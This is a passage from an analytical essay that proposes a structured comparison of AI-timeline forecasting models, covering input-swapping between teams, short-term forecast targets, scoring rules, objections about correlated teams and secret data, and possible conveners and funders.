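Epoch AI was surprised by how quickly explosive economic growth arises in GATE and by how robust the finding is, but it is a finding about one model. Teams can separate the effect of a model's equations from the effect of its inputs by running their models on each other's inputs.

Each team runs its model with its own inputs and then with the other team's. The dates in this example are invented:

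| | A's inputs | B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2029 | 2034 |
| Model B | 2032 | 2038 |

The published forecasts would be 2029 and 2038, 9 years apart. Switching from A's inputs to B's delays the forecast date by 5 years in model A and 6 years in model B, an average of 5.5. Switching from model A to model B delays it by 3 years with A's inputs and 4 years with B's, an average of 3.5. Differences in inputs therefore explain 5.5 of the 9 years, and differences in model structure explain the other 3.5.

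The averages are needed because the size of each effect depends on which change is made first. Changing the inputs first attributes 5 years to the inputs and 4 to the model, while changing the model first attributes 6 to the inputs and 3 to the model. The one-year difference is an interaction: model B is more sensitive to the inputs than model A. Averaging the two orders splits the interaction equally between the inputs and the model, as the Shapley–Owen method did for climate policy scenarios.

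If both teams used the same inputs, their results would still differ by 3 or 4 years. To find out which inputs matter, they could swap inputs in groups, such as compute growth, AI's current abilities and the difficulty of finding new ideas. Three groups give eight combinations of the two teams' values, so each model needs eight runs.

Translating the inputs is the hard part. GATE and Davidson's model start from the brain, while the AI Futures Model starts from time horizons or coding speed-ups. All three convert their starting point into the amount of effective compute that a milestone requires, and the teams can exchange that number if they first agree on the milestone and the units. They can't exchange an input that has no counterpart in the other model, so its effect counts as a difference in structure. The 3.5 years could therefore include the effects of some inputs that nobody managed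 to translate. Where the two teams disagree about a translation, they should run both versions.

Teams should also exchange whole parameter ranges, not just central values. Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 from the same simple extrapolation, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. That two-month difference is small compared with a nine-year gap, but it could be much larger in a model where progress speeds up sharply once one parameter passes a threshold.

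### Targets that come due within months

Most of the milestones may be years away, so the teams would also forecast four quantities three and six months ahead:

| Quantity | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training run | Epoch AI's estimates | Companies don't always disclose it |
| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies | Company reports and filings | Prices and marketing affect it too |
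| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Models outgrow the benchmarks |
| AI's speed-up of research | An outside assessor such as METR | Very uncertain, based partly on secret data |

The Epoch index combines 37 benchmarks, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so it is less sensitive to a flaw in any one of them. Todd also attributes the apparent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. The target should therefore be the combined revenue of several companies, because a single company can grow by taking customers from a rival, which is weak evidence about AI's abilities.

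The research speed-up is the most relevant of the four and the hardest to measure. Staff surveys are a poor substitute for an outside assessment. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers using early-2025 tools believed AI had made them 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was consistent with any speed-up from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could say whether a forecast of 1.5 or 2.5 had been better.

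The organizers could use the weighted interval score from the epidemic hubs, on a log scale. They also need a naive baseline. A good way to choose one is to fit several simple curves to past data and compare how well each predicts data left out of the fit, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does. With this method, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, so a baseline that assumes constant growth may be too easy to beat.

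An intercomparison has to fix its scoring rule before the results are in. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario, they found that real progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace if they first grouped the predictions by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% if they weighted every prediction equally. They explained which version they preferred, but a team that chose its rule after seeing the scores could easily pick the more flattering one.

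Doing well on these targets would be weak evidence that a model is right about later milestones. Suppose AI's time horizon is now doubling every four months in two models, but one keeps that pace while each doubling in the other takes 10% less time than the one before. After six months their predictions differ by only about 3%, far too little for any benchmark to detect. But ten doublings take 40 months in the first model and 26 in the second. Similarly, the cost floors in solar models made no difference until costs fell to them.

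The four quantities are also related. One unusually good AI system can raise revenue, benchmark scores and research speed in the same quarter, so a team that predicts all four quantities correctly may have been right about only one underlying development. Large failures are more informative. For example, the AI Futures Model did not predict the speed-up that its forecasters inferred from METR's report.

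### Objections and replies

The most obvious problem is that there are too few independent teams. In a review of GATE, Greenblatt describes the audience for detailed AI forecasting as "people like me, Tom, Daniel K., Eli", and most of the people who build the models belong to the same circle. Newer work also draws on their models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition between AI companies, assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and compares this with the AI Futures Model's medians of 9 to 18 months. If six teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined results provide only about as much information as those of 1.7 independent teams.

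This is a decisive objection to averaging the teams' dates and treating the result as the judgment of a whole field, but a much weaker objection to the two tests. Exchanging inputs works just as well between friends, and may even go faster because they understand each other's models. The organizers can also recruit more widely, and Sarma and colleagues suggest econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

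Events may also overtake the scenarios. AIMIP's organizers wrote their proposal in December 2024 and the second version of its specification in August 2025, and Ai2 introduced the project publicly in May 2026. AI timelines can move by more than a year in three months, so a comparison of them that took this long would be based on out-of-date inputs by the time it was published. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

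A round should therefore take about eight weeks, with scenarios that specify growth rates from the start date instead of fixed levels for each year. Teams should also deposit working code, so that the organizers could rerun an old submission with new data in an afternoon and see how much of a team's next revision came from the data and how much from changes to the model. But the groups are small, and a new round every quarter would take up a lot of their time. If the forecasters who expect automated AI research in 2027 are right, there may be time for only two or three rounds anyway.

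Some of the best evidence is secret, like the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment because it could speed up other developers. A forecaster with friends at a laboratory may know things that others don't, and anyone comparing the forecasts would wrongly attribute the resulting difference to judgment.

Outside assessors can reduce this problem by giving all teams the same few numbers at the same time, without the evidence behind them. The arrangement between METR and Anthropic suggests that an assessor can have access and remain independent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Sarma and colleagues propose that laboratories share internal data through a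 trusted consortium. If an assessor's number is wrong, however, every team will make the same error and the spread of their results won't reveal it, so each team should also run its model with public data only.

Finally, newspapers and officials may mistake the middle of the results for a consensus. This has already happened to a single team. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were later. Medians also don't show how uncertain each forecaster is. The forecasts with median takeoff times of 9 to 18 months have 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

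A combined date, such as a midpoint of 2033 or 2034 between models A and B, could be a year that neither team considers especially likely. The organizers could lead with something more useful, such as each model's probability that AI will reach a milestone before 2030. This would work better than just withholding the combined date, which a journalist could easily calculate. If the probabilities range from 15% to 60%, a government has reason to prepare for both an early date and a late one.

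### Who could run it, and the smallest useful version

The convener shouldn't own one of the models or depend on an AI company. This counts against Epoch AI, which built GATE, and the Anthropic Institute, where Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios, though both should take part. RAND has its own growth model but could convene a comparison limited to timelines. METR is more valuable as the source of measurements than as the convener. The Forecasting Research Institute may be the best choice. Many of Karger's co-authors work there, so it has recent experience collecting quantile forecasts under shared AI scenarios. It would need a partner, perhaps a university group, that can read and run other people's code.

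Sarma and colleagues name the National Science Foundation, the US defense and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA, and private philanthropy as possible funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is an obvious candidate because it paid for Karger's survey. But it also published Davidson's takeoff model, so a second funder would make the comparison more credible. Companies could contribute data and computing time without having a say in the scenarios or what the organizers publish.

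A useful first version could leave out the four scenarios. It needs two models, one milestone, the four runs of the input exchange, and five or six outsiders to set one model's parameters. GATE and Davidson's model would be the easiest pair because both use a brain-based compute requirement, but that similarity means comparing them would reveal less about structure. GATE and the AI Futures Model are a better choice, even if translating their inputs takes most of the time. Every participant would seal a first answer and forecast revenue and the Epoch index three months ahead. Two people could probably organize this in six weeks. They should publish the translated input file with the results so that a third team can add its model later.
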